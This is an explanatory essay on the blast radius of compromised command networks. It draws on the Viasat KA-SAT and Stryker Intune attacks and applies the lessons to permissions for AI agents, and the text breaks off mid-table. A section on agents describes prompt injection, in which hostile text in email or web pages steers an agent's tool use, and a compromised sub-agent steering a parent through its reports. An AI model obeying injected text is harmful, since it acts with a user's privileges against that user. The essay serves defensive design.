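# The Blast Radius of Compromised Command Networks, and What It Teaches About Permissions for AI Agents

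## What blast radius means, and why command networks enlarge it

In computer security, the blast radius of an account, machine or program is everything an attacker could read, change or destroy after taking it over. The server that installs software on every laptop in a company has a much larger blast radius than a typical office clerk's laptop, because whoever controls the server can give orders to all the laptops. The accounts, servers and channels that carry these orders form a command network, which engineers also call the control or management plane. A hub is a single point in that network with authority over many others. In 2022 attackers used the management commands of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network to disable tens of thousands of modems. AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, raise a similar problem because one agent may have access to a company's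 mail, code and customer records at once.

Blast radius differs from the chance of compromise, which is how likely an attacker is to get in, and from realised damage, which is what the attacker did. Suppose an intruder takes over a server that manages 1,000 devices and wipes 40 of them before an engineer disconnects it. The realised damage is 40 devices, but the blast radius was all 1,000. A better password would have made the break-in less likely without reducing the blast radius. Past losses are a poor measure of blast radius because a small loss may be due to luck or to an intruder who wanted little. A 2024 talk at a USENIX conference for reliability engineers describes working out the radius from a system's design instead, by tracing each way the system can fail to the worst effect of that failure.

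Much official guidance now starts with the blast radius. Under "zero trust", an approach that grants no access merely because a request comes from inside the network, defenders assume that someone has already broken in. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* treat a breach as inevitable or as likely to have happened already. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, recommends small network segments in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), partly because they shrink the "blast area" of a compromised resource. Treating compromise as certain helps designers focus on how much an intruder would gain, but deciding how much to spend still requires some estimate of how likely a compromise is.

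### An organisation as a graph

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) represents a large organisation as a directed graph. The nodes are machines, accounts and security groups (named sets of accounts that share permissions), and an arrow, or edge, from one node to another means that the first can control the second. In the paper's small example, Alice has logged in to her desktop computer, so the desktop can do anything her account can do. Her account administers her laptop and belongs to a project group that administers a test machine. An attacker who takes over the desktop can follow the edges to the laptop and the test machine. If an administrator removes Alice from the group, the path to the test machine disappears without any change to the machine itself.

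The model extends to AI agents. Let the nodes be accounts, machines and agents, and draw an edge from A to B if A can command B or can obtain B's credentials, the secrets (passwords, keys, tokens) that prove a right to act. Write $R(v)$ for the set of nodes an attacker can reach from node $v$ by following edges, $v$ included. The blast radius is that set, with each member weighted by what the attacker could do there and for how long:

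$$B(v) = \sum_{u \in R(v)} h(u, a, t)$$

Here $h$ is the harm possible at node $u$, $a$ is the strongest action open to the attacker (read, write or destroy), and $t$ is the time the access lasts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, reports similar graph-based definitions, which count every resource a subject can access in a permission graph.

Direct permissions understate this reach. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), use the word "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly. The blast radius includes the attacker's initial domain, the domains of everything the attacker can control from there, and so on until there is nothing new to add. Permission to read a file normally doesn't extend the blast radius beyond that file, unless the file contains a credential.

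Take an operator's account, a management server and 1,000 devices. The account can command the server, and the server can command each device. The company also has an office network of 200 computers, none of which has an edge to the server. Then someone connects the office network to the server, so that staff can look after devices from their desks, and saves a working administrator's login on the office computers. (The numbers are invented.)

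| What the attacker takes over | Devices in reach, no office edge | Devices in reach, with office edge |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1 | 1 |
| Management server | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Operator's account | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One office computer | 0 | 1,000 |

The new edge raises the number of nodes that can command the whole fleet from two to 202, though the server's own blast radius stays the same. If each node had an independent 1% chance per year of being compromised, the yearly chance that an intruder gains command of the fleet would rise from about 2% to about 87%. Office computers share software and users, so their break-ins tend to cluster and the true figure would be lower than 87%, but it would still be higher than before the edge was added. The edge exists only if an attacker would have both a network route to the server and a valid credential or exploitable flaw.

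The weights can matter as much as the count. If the saved login had only allowed staff to read device status, an intruder in the office could have learned about all 1,000 devices but wiped none. Limiting how long a login lasts is less dependable. A login that expires after ten minutes protects 900 of the devices if the server handles ten a minute, but none if the server can broadcast an order to all of them in a few seconds.

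Edges can also run from the commanded machine back to the commander. Dunagan and colleagues explain this with Kerberos, a widely used login system. After a user logs in, the machine keeps a ticket that lets it act on the user's behalf, and an attacker who takes over the machine can use the ticket. If an administrator with power over all 1,000 devices logs in to one of them this way, an attacker who takes over that device can reach all the others. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* concludes that when Bob administers a central login server from his workstation, the workstation needs as much protection as the server. So does every machine where the workstation's other administrators log in.

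Such paths were common in the one organisation that Dunagan and colleagues analysed in detail, which had several hundred thousand users and machines. An attacker who controlled almost any machine there could take over many others. With the researchers' software and a few hours' work, an administrator could find changes that cut the number of machines from which an attack could spread to a large part of the organisation by 96%. Results from one organisation don't show how common such paths are elsewhere, and in 2009 the researchers knew of no attack of this type inside a large enterprise. By the time of The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths*, the security firm SpecterOps described moving from one captured identity to the next as how intruders usually proceed.

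### Why organisations centralise command

Organisations have good reasons to accept hubs, starting with speed. If the 1,000 devices need an urgent security fix and a technician spends 15 minutes on each, the job takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, and attackers can exploit the flaw on every device not yet fixed. A management server could finish in an afternoon. The hub therefore makes each device less likely to be compromised, even though it adds a node from which an attacker could reach them all. Central command also keeps settings uniform, so no machine is left running outdated software, and it gives auditors one place to check who may do what and who did it. When an employee leaves or a password is stolen, an administrator can revoke access once instead of on every device.

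Even in its advice on dividing networks, CISA tells organisations to look for ways to manage their segmentation policies centrally, because the policies are difficult to maintain and validate across offices, cloud services and remote staff. In one of its scenarios, an organisation ends up with a single enforcement point for all connections between its users' machines and its services. CISA also says that small segments limit an intruder's movement but are hard to develop and maintain, while large ones are easier to manage but need more protection inside. Google, in its handbook on secure and reliable systems, similarly suggests dividing a single service into a separate compartment for each operation as a reasonable balance. Separate rules for the permitted values within each operation would be tighter, but the complexity would compound across the system.

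Some of the risk people attribute to centralisation comes from how they implement it. The simplest way to run a maintenance script on many machines is to log in to each with one powerful account, which leaves that account's ticket on all of them. Dunagan and colleagues describe an alternative in which the powerful account creates a temporary local account on each machine, runs the script through it and then deletes it, without exposing its own ticket. They converted an existing script with fewer than 20 lines of new code. This method keeps the speed and removes the backward edges, but the forward edges remain because whoever holds the powerful account still commands every machine.

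An organisation has to split the hub itself to shorten the forward reach. Google runs a separate copy of its job control system in each location, and machines there accept jobs only from the local copy. Google believes a single controller for the whole company would be a valuable target. How much this split reduces the probability of a large loss depends on how independent the copies are.

### Credentials and least privilege

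Programs, like people, hold credentials. A service account is an identity under which a program runs, and several programs may share one. Google points out that an attacker who takes over one of these programs can act as the shared identity across the network and reach all the data the others can, which in effect compromises them too. Google therefore advises separate identities for, say, a photo service and a chat service, even if the same team runs both.

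An OAuth token is a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf, within a stated scope. For example, a scheduling tool might be allowed to read a calendar but not send mail. Usually, anyone who obtains the token can use it. The blast radius of a stolen token depends on its scope, the user's account and how long the token stays valid. Replacing credentials regularly forces a thief to come back for new ones, which gives defenders more chances to notice. Google notes that if the replacement mechanism fails, legitimate services can also lose access.

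The classic rule for setting scopes is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In their airline example, a boarding agent may print the passenger list for the flights that agent handles, but a reservation agent, who can book and cancel seats for named people, may not. They favored the rule because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In the graph, least privilege deletes edges or reduces their weight.

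Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles can support opposite conclusions about hubs. "Least common mechanism" means minimising the machinery that all users share, which is a reason to avoid a single management server. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping designs small and simple enough to inspect line by line, and one well-examined server may satisfy that better than fifty neglected ones. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

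### The confused deputy

An attacker can use the authority behind a credential without stealing the credential. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in that directory and allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

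The compiler had permission to change that file, but the user did not. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who invoked it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each action. Obvious patches did not work well. Checking for the billing file's name would miss other sensitive files, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

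Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

Least privilege would have solved only part of this problem. If the company had restricted the compiler to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have named the statistics file and ruined it. Narrow permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but removing the confusion requires each request to carry the authority of the person who made it.

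### Agents that take orders from text

AI agents combine these problems. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work for a user by calling tools in a loop. A tool call is a request to software outside the model. An agent asked to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary might call a search tool, then a tool that opens messages, then one that writes a file. After each call, it reads the result and chooses the next step.

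That reading exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which it follows text in an email, web page or document as though it were an instruction. McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the agent then acts with the privileges of a user who never sees the attack. The "trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison, is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to a stranger who has no account on the system. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. That figure does not measure how many attempts succeeded.

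Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) links agents to Hardy's story and recommends capabilities again. The problem is harder for agents in one respect. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so an engineer could attach separate authorities to them, but a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as text in the same context. A designer also can't simply forbid new instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, finds that it depends on a second issue, and sensibly summarises both. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have no reliable way to establish the source.

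The least privilege an agent needs also changes from task to task. To post a comment on issue 745, it needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, it needs different permissions, which nobody could have listed when installing it. In practice, agents often inherit all of their creator's permissions. A healthcare governance specialist quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) described how someone with access to patient records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then get the records through the agent. As Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, what counts is what the agent is able to do. A warning in its prompt doesn't reduce that, though it may make misuse less likely.

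Text also adds a new kind of edge to the graph. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of agents with two layers. On the technical layer, compromise spreads through shared credentials and tools with probability $q$ per edge. On the semantic layer, an edge joins two agents if one can put content in front of the other, and the second accepts a harmful request with probability $p$. When it does, the second agent is working normally and using its own legitimate permissions. Blast radius is a worst-case measure, so a semantic edge counts in full whenever $p$ is above zero. The size of $p$ affects how likely the damage is.

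*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the resources within its permitted scope whose assigned risk score fits its remaining risk budget. It proves that if each delegation to a sub-agent only narrows the scope and the budget, the sub-agent's blast radius can never exceed its parent's. The proof is sound for authority that the sub-agent exercises itself. But a parent normally reads what its sub-agent sends back, and that report is a semantic edge to an agent with wider permissions, through which a compromised sub-agent could affect resources outside its own blast radius.

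An AI agent with broad tools therefore resembles a management server that can be controlled through the text it reads. Suppose such an agent replaced the server in the earlier example and read incoming email to find out which devices need attention. Anyone who could email it would then have a possible path to all 1,000 devices. If the resemblance is close enough, the measures that delete edges in networks should also protect agents. The resemblance could break down because a server applies a fixed rule to each credential, while a model blocks injected text only with some probability. If it blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. Isolation is also less practical for an agent. The company in the example can cut its office network off from the management server and lose some convenience, but an agent that reads nothing from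 outside can do little of the work people want it for.

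## Viasat KA-SAT, 2022: management commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems

KA-SAT is a satellite that has carried commercial broadband to Europe since 2011. In April 2021 the American company Viasat finished buying it, along with a wholesale broadband business, from the French operator Eutelsat. Eutelsat's Italian subsidiary Skylogic kept running the ground network for Viasat under a transition agreement, and independent distributors sold the service to customers, most of them households. The network served between 110,000 and 120,000 modems at the time of the attack, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, which covers a 2023 talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca.

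Viasat published its incident report, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), five weeks after the event. At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the company detected heavy malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine or equipment attached to them, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Viasat and Skylogic staff forced the offending modems off the network, but new ones took their place for several hours, while the total number of connected modems slowly fell. Over about 45 minutes starting around 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe left the network and did not attempt to reconnect. All of them belonged to one consumer partition, a part of the network reserved for a particular group of customers.

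The break-in began the evening before. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, which covers the same talk, places the first login attempts at a management centre in Turin at 5 p.m. local time, about eleven hours before Viasat detected the traffic. Several attempts failed before one succeeded. US and European governments attributed the attack to Russia in May 2022.

### From one login to the whole partition

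The attackers' authority grew in four steps. They first got in through a VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach an internal network over the internet. Viasat said a misconfiguration in the appliance gave them remote access to what it calls the network's trusted management segment. According to The Record, the attackers could see on servers there how many modems were online, among other things. As far as public accounts show, they could now read a good deal of information but could not yet send commands.

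The attackers then moved laterally into the segment that Skylogic used to operate the network. This was the hub in the earlier graph, with an edge to every modem in the partition. From there they sent what Viasat described as "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of residential modems at once. The commands were legitimate in that the modems were built to accept commands of that kind and the segment was authorized to send them. They caused key data in each modem's flash memory, which stores its software when the power is off, to be overwritten, and the modem could no longer join the network.

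A Viasat official told Air Force Magazine that the attackers had used "the normal function of the management plane". The management plane controlled customers' terminals so that they could communicate with the satellite, which included changing their software configuration. Because the operator could do this remotely instead of sending a technician to every home, the attackers didn't have to break into the modems one by one.

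### Modems, wind turbines and the Ukrainian army

Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine, where the attack hit most of the active modems, and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Colaluca later gave a total of 40,000 to 45,000 modems, or 33% to 41% of the network. By 30 March 2022 the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

Most of those replacements were a convenience, because a factory reset could restore the old modems. But the attack had damaged the channel Viasat would normally have used to repair them. A modem that couldn't connect couldn't download the fix, so the recovery relied on a mix of over-the-air updates, technician visits and new modems sent by post, Air Force Magazine reported. Some distributors left the new modems in their warehouses. Thousands of modems never came back into service.

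The best-known effect outside Ukraine was on wind power. The German manufacturer Enercon lost normal remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode, according to a company statement carried by Evwind, although some news reports called the incident a malfunction. Enercon had reconnected over 95% of the turbines by 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022).

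Colaluca said that Viasat had not known a large wind farm depended on its service. Viasat also did not always know when Ukrainian or other military users had bought ordinary subscriptions through a distributor. To calculate the blast radius in advance, it could have counted the modems within reach of the operations segment, but it had no good way to estimate the harm term, $h$, for each of them.

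It is unclear how much the attack hurt Ukraine's army. The Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora spoke soon afterwards of "a really huge loss in communications", which many people took to mean military communications. He later said the effect on military communications had not been huge. Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* finds from a recording that his first remark wasn't specifically about the military, so the two statements may not conflict.

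### Legitimate commands and a wiper

The day after Viasat's report, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, two researchers at the security firm SentinelOne, questioned it in *AcidRain*. They found it hard to see how legitimate commands could do so much damage, and suggested that the attackers had used the management system to push out a wiper, a program that destroys stored data. Their candidate was a program they named AcidRain, which someone in Italy had uploaded to a public malware database on 15 March. The pattern it writes over a device's memory matched the pattern found in an attacked modem.

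Viasat replied that SentinelOne's analysis was consistent with its own findings, because the attackers had run the destructive program "using a legitimate management command". *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case page kept by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, presents SentinelOne's analysis as an alternative to Viasat's account. Given Viasat's reply, the two are better read as parts of one account, in which the command delivered and started the program, and the program erased the modems' memory.

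Independent forensic evidence supports this account. In Reversemode's *VIASAT incident*, the researcher Ruben Santamarta compared the memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one. The attacked modem's memory held the destructive pattern. In the working modem's software, he found a management function that could install and run a program without checking its signature (a cryptographic proof of who made it) and without a full software upgrade. He noted that he had no proof the attackers used this function.

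If they did, it would explain why Viasat reported no evidence that anyone had used or compromised its standard process for distributing modem software. That statement is otherwise hard to reconcile with Colaluca's 2023 talk. In The Record's account of the talk, the attackers reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems and sent the wiper from there. *Hacktivism Goes Orbital* (Thummala and Falco, 2024) describes the same path. The attackers may have used the update server without following the usual update process, or Viasat may have learned more after March 2022, but the published accounts don't settle the question.

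Viasat itself explicitly referred to malware in *Defending KA-SAT*, its talk at the 2023 DEF CON security conference. The abstract, by Saunders and Colaluca, says the company's engineers established in less than 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' memory in a distinctive pattern. They later reverse-engineered the attackers' toolkit and confirmed that it would produce that pattern. The talk also covered several separate attacks on the network that continued for many weeks and seemed intended to keep customers offline. CyberScoop reports that in one of these attacks, Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, and any modem that lost its connection could not reconnect.

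Gregory Falco, an aerospace security researcher, had earlier told Valentino, a journalist at *Aerospace America*, that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for Viasat's account of malicious traffic, since a wiped modem can't send anything. But Viasat reported traffic from some modems in Ukraine more than an hour before the main wave of losses, and a modem can send traffic before it is wiped. The figures given in 2023 also support Viasat's account, although Viasat is the only source for them. Santamarta guessed that the traffic was meant to distract Skylogic's engineers.

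The first step of the attack remains the least understood. Colaluca said in 2023 that Viasat still didn't know how the attackers had gained access to the VPN. They had not exploited a previously unknown flaw or a default password, and the company had considered whether an insider helped. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) acknowledges in its case study that the attackers' preparation is also a matter of inference. One customer told Santamarta that his modem failed at around 08:00 UTC, about three hours after the main wave had passed, and that delay remains unexplained.

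### The partition that held

Viasat's government customers and its mobility customers, such as airlines, used the same satellite on the night of the attack, but those Viasat managed directly were unaffected. Sharing the satellite therefore did not expose them to the damage. Viasat attributed the difference to who managed each group, as Skylogic ran the consumer partition and Viasat ran the service for the other two. An official told Air Force Magazine that "the controls we have around those users kept them safe", but did not describe the controls.

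This is reasonable evidence that separate management limits damage, but it doesn't prove that the boundary would have withstood an attack. The attackers may have had no authority over the government users, or they may never have tried to get it. They could reach at least part of their likely target, Ukrainian military communications, without leaving the consumer partition, because some military users had bought commercial service through distributors. Viasat has since strengthened the divisions between users, especially for government services, as its engineering executive Phil Mar explained in Via Satellite's *Three Years Post KA-SAT Attack, Viasat Exec Talks Lessons Learned* (2025).

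The blast radius may have been larger than the damage. The Viasat officials who spoke to Air Force Magazine said that the penetrated management network also managed other Eutelsat networks. If the attackers could command terminals there too, those networks escaped because the attackers left them alone. The officials also claimed that the controls on Viasat's own global network would have stopped the attack. Nobody has tested that claim in public, and Viasat had an interest in blaming its contractor, though it had owned KA-SAT for ten months by then.

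No public account mentions a limit within the consumer partition that would have stopped someone with one operator's access from commanding nearly all of its modems. The commands worked across national borders, so an attack apparently aimed at Ukraine also disconnected German wind turbines. Many modems on the network survived, but Colaluca said the affected ones were mostly in certain regions or customer groups, so the attackers' choice of targets may explain the survivals better than any internal barrier. Viasat has not published the size of the partition, so outsiders cannot work out what share of it was lost.

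### A valid command as the weapon

Falco argued to Valentino that a zero-trust design would have made the VPN break-in harmless, because Viasat would have had to confirm that every command was genuine, even one from inside the network. But if "genuine" means that a command has the right form and comes from an authorised place, these commands would probably have passed the test. Bailey and Tinney (2026) point out in *SpaceCOP* that authenticating a spacecraft command establishes who sent it but not whether it is safe or expected. Their examples include a command to fire a thruster outside the planned manoeuvre period. They recommend onboard software that compares each command with normal behaviour.

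A similar check on a modem would have helped only in part. A modem could refuse to run an unsigned program, but it couldn't detect that tens of thousands of other modems were receiving the same order, which was the most abnormal thing about the attack. To a single modem, an instruction to install something looks like maintenance. Only a component that monitors the whole fleet can detect the pattern, and it has to be outside the hub's control, or an intruder in the hub could switch it off. The same gap exists for AI agents, because a check on whether an agent may use a tool will pass a destructive call that falls within the agent's permissions. The gap isn't limited to satellite networks either, since the attackers who wiped computers at the medical technology company Stryker in 2026 also used ordinary management commands.

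The outcome of the Viasat attack shows that certain checks, if they existed, failed to stop the attackers, but it seldom shows whether a check was missing, badly configured or bypassed.

| Check | What the outcome shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier between the VPN and the operations segment | Any barrier failed | Whether the attackers had a second credential to get past it |
| Limit on how many modems one operator can command | No limit held at the scale of tens of thousands | Whether a limit existed that the operator's position could override |
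| Approval by a second person | No approval step stopped the commands | Whether the attackers controlled both accounts or went around the step |
| Signature check on programs sent to modems | The modems ran a hostile program | Whether the check was missing, switched off or satisfied |
| Second proof of identity at the VPN | Nothing definite | Whether Skylogic required one |
| Alarm after failed logins | Nothing definite | Whether an alarm sounded and whether anyone acted on it |

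The limit on scale is the safest inference in the table, and the timing shows that a useful limit would have had to act automatically. If 40,000 modems dropped out in the 45-minute wave, nearly 900 were lost each minute. Staff were busy with the malicious traffic at the time. Even if an alert engineer had taken ten minutes to understand the falling numbers and cut off the operations segment, about 9,000 modems would have been lost.

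Comments by Mar and Colaluca suggest that Viasat's access controls were weak in 2022. Mar told Via Satellite that the company took over operations from its partner, tightened administrators' access to the parts of the network that manage modems, and replaced the entire ground segment, which he called a key area of vulnerability. Colaluca conceded that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have mitigated the less sophisticated part of the attack. These comments don't show which control was missing, because a company will strengthen nearly everything after such an attack.

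One of the tools that helped secure the network afterwards has since become a commercial product. Toropin (2026), in *AI-assisted tool helped secure satellite communication system after 2022 Russian hacking*, describes it as combining mathematics and AI to search software and connected devices for vulnerabilities. Like a better password, this kind of search mainly lowers the chance of a break-in and does little to reduce the blast radius.

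## Stryker, 2026: device-management commands that wiped a company's computers

Companies manage their employees' laptops and phones much as Viasat managed its modems, by sending commands from a central service such as Microsoft Intune. From a web console, an administrator can install applications, run scripts and change security settings on every device enrolled in the service, wherever it is. The administrator can also wipe a device, which erases it and returns it to its factory state. Remote wipe is meant for devices that are lost, stolen or kept by former employees, so it has to work without the consent of whoever is holding the device. An intruder who can send the command doesn't need that consent either.

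Stryker is a Michigan company that makes surgical tools, implants and hospital beds. On 11 March 2026, an attack disrupted its computer systems worldwide. The company sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest hub outside the United States, and callers to its American headquarters heard a recorded message about a "building emergency".

### Three accounts of 11 March

Stryker's own account has the least detail about the method. In a *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) filed that day with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of listed companies, Stryker reported a global disruption to its "Microsoft environment" and no sign of ransomware or malware. It did not mention Intune, wiping or the number of devices affected. A second *Form 8-K* (2026), dated 12 March, added that order processing, manufacturing and shipping were still disrupted. In a further *Current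 Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on 23 March, Stryker revised its account to say that the disruption had extended beyond the Microsoft environment and that investigators had found a malicious file. The intruder had used the file to run commands and hide its activity, but the file could not spread.

The details about wiping come from unnamed sources. One told the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Intune to send a remote wipe to all connected devices, but did not say how many. A source, possibly the same one, gave the news site BleepingComputer a fuller version, which Paganini (2026) relays in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. In that version, the attacker compromised an administrator's account, created a new Global Administrator, the role with the broadest powers over a Microsoft customer's accounts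 and services, and then wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC.

The attackers, a group called Handala, claimed much more damage. They said they had erased over 200,000 servers, phones and other systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data. The security firm Palo Alto Networks links Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry, and the group described the attack as retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. No public evidence confirms the 200,000 figure, and there are reasons to doubt it. Handala also said it had shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, but the company's website listed employees in only 61. Stryker has 56,000 employees, so 80,000 devices would be about 1.4 per employee, which is plausible where many people have both a laptop and a phone, while Handala's figure would be about 3.6. Damage outside the Microsoft environment could account for some of the difference,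 but Stryker has not described any on that scale.

The best on-record support for the claim that the attack used Intune is an alert that CISA (2026) issued on 18 March with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker. In it, CISA treats the attack as a reason to protect endpoint management systems (software like Intune) against misuse of their legitimate functions. CISA did not confirm the number of devices or the new Global Administrator.

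If BleepingComputer's times are right, the wipes ran from 1 to 4 a.m. Michigan time, at an average of about 440 devices a minute. At that rate, a half-hour delay in noticing the attack and revoking the account would have let the attackers wipe over 13,000 devices.

Stryker's blast radius included some employees' own phones. Krebs on Security quotes an Irish Examiner report in which one worker said that "anyone with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had their devices wiped". That may be too sweeping, because the company's power over a phone depends on how the owner enrolled it. Intune also has a "retire" command, which removes company data and leaves personal data alone. But an employee who gives the company full control of a phone in order to read work email also gives that control to anyone who takes over the company's administrator accounts.

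### The products that kept working

The attack did not harm Stryker's products for hospitals, according to the company's *Customer Updates* (2026). Its care.ai monitoring platform runs on Google's cloud and its Vocera Ease messaging service on Amazon's, both separate from the corporate network. SurgiCount, which tracks surgical sponges, has its own isolated cloud with no standard network path to the Microsoft environment. In terms of the earlier graph, the account that could wipe a salesperson's laptop apparently had no edge to these systems.

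Some of Stryker's explanations are less convincing than others. The company said that several Vocera products were not susceptible because they run on Linux instead of Windows. But phones, which do not run Windows either, were reportedly lost, which suggests that enrolment mattered more than the operating system. Vocera Ease logs its users in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Stryker said that this component was outside the attack. A Global Administrator has power over one customer's directory of accounts, so Ease was beyond the intruder's reach only if it used a different directory from the one the intruder controlled. Stryker has not said whether it did, or whether the intruder could have reached Ease and left it alone.

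The separation protected Stryker's products but not its supply chain. Hospitals postponed some operations because Stryker could not ship the personalised implants for them on time. A professional at a large university medical system told Krebs on Security that the system could not order the surgical supplies it normally bought from Stryker.

### Recovery and cost

Production, shipping and order processing were down for nearly a month, MedTech Dive reported. Stryker said in its quarterly report filed in May, *Form 10-Q* (2026), that its factories were fully operational and its ordering systems restored. By then it had concluded that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results.

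Sales grew 2.6% in that quarter, compared with 10% to nearly 12% in each quarter of 2025, though the sale of a spinal implants business explains a little of the slowdown. Organic sales, which exclude acquisitions and disposals, were about $317 million below the consensus forecast, according to an analyst's calculation reported by MedTech Dive. Higher manufacturing and supply costs, mainly from idle production time, reduced the gross margin by two percentage points, or about $120 million on sales of $6 billion.

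Stryker delayed many of these sales rather than losing them. Its revenue grew by more than 9% in the second quarter. The chief executive, Kevin Lobo, expected the backlog of orders to reach a manageable level by the end of the third quarter. Orders for hospital beds were taking the longest to fill, and the company was still paying for repairs to its IT systems.

Stryker's investigation was still open in May, and the company had not publicly explained how the intruder got the first account. CISA's advice doesn't show which protections Stryker lacked.

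### CISA's alert

CISA made three recommendations, based on guidance that Microsoft (2026) had published days earlier in *Best practices for securing Microsoft Intune*.

The first is narrower administrative roles, which limit both what an administrator can do and which devices the administrator can do it to. Suppose a company divides 80,000 devices equally among 20 regional administrators. An intruder who takes over one administrator's account can wipe 4,000 devices instead of 80,000. This doesn't help if the intruder takes over a Global Administrator's account, which has authority over every region. Microsoft therefore advises companies to assign such roles to few people, not to use them for daily work and to grant them only for limited periods.

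The second recommendation is phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key, which doesn't produce a code that an employee could type into a fake website. Like a better password, it doesn't change the blast radius. It also doesn't help if a thief steals the token that keeps an administrator signed in after a genuine login, so Microsoft recommends a separate plan for stolen tokens.

The third is Multi Admin Approval, an Intune setting under which a second administrator has to approve sensitive actions. The procedure in Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* has four steps:

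1. An administrator creates an access policy, which names a type of action to protect and a group of people who may approve it. Wipe, retire and delete commands together form one type. The policy takes effect only after a second administrator has approved it.
2. When someone later orders a wipe, Intune holds the command and attaches the person's written justification. The rule also covers commands sent by a program through Intune's interface for software, so a script can't get around it.
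3. A member of the approver group accepts or rejects the request. Nobody can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator.
4. The person who made the request returns and selects "Complete", and Intune carries out the command. A request that nobody takes further expires after three days.

The procedure takes time, and Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so an administrator who wants to wipe a stolen laptop on a Sunday night has to phone an approver. Microsoft suggests companies keep an emergency route and review its use afterwards. If that route skips the second approval, anyone who can use it can wipe devices alone, so a calculation of blast radius has to include the route.

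### An intruder who can create approvers

An obvious objection is that the Stryker intruder reportedly created an administrator. Someone who can do that might create the second approver too.

Intune's rules make this harder, because a new administrator is not automatically an approver. An approver's account has to belong to the group named in the policy, and that group needs a role in Intune. A company can also require approval for changes to Intune's roles and access policies. An intruder with powers only in Intune would therefore struggle to become both requester and approver. But the company's Entra directory, which is outside Intune, holds the accounts and group memberships, and a Global Administrator can normally change both. The objection is correct for an intruder with that role, who could control both the requesting and the approving account.

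Microsoft warns that a company can lock itself out if it requires approval for role changes before its approvers have the roles they need. To recover, an administrator must delete the policy, correct the roles and create the policy again. An intruder with the same permissions could delete the policy instead of getting approval. CISA also warns, in *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies*, that putting the wrong accounts in the approver group can lead to unauthorised scripts and applications. Recast Software, which sells device-management tools, cautions that relying on approval alone may give a company a false sense of security.

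The control works on one condition: the approver's identity must lie outside the requester's blast radius. The same goes for anything else that could produce or waive an approval. Let $r$ be the requesting account, and let $A$ be the set containing the approvers' accounts, the list of who may approve, and the policy itself. With $R(r)$ as before for everything an attacker can reach from $r$, the condition is

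$$A \cap R(r) = \varnothing$$

This covers an attacker who starts from the requester's account. An attacker could also start somewhere that gives access to both people's accounts, such as a help desk that can reset both passwords or a workstation that both administrators use. To stop a lone intruder, a company has to check that no such shared point exists, or protect any it finds as carefully as the power to wipe every device.

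| What the intruder controls | Effect of requiring approval for wipes |
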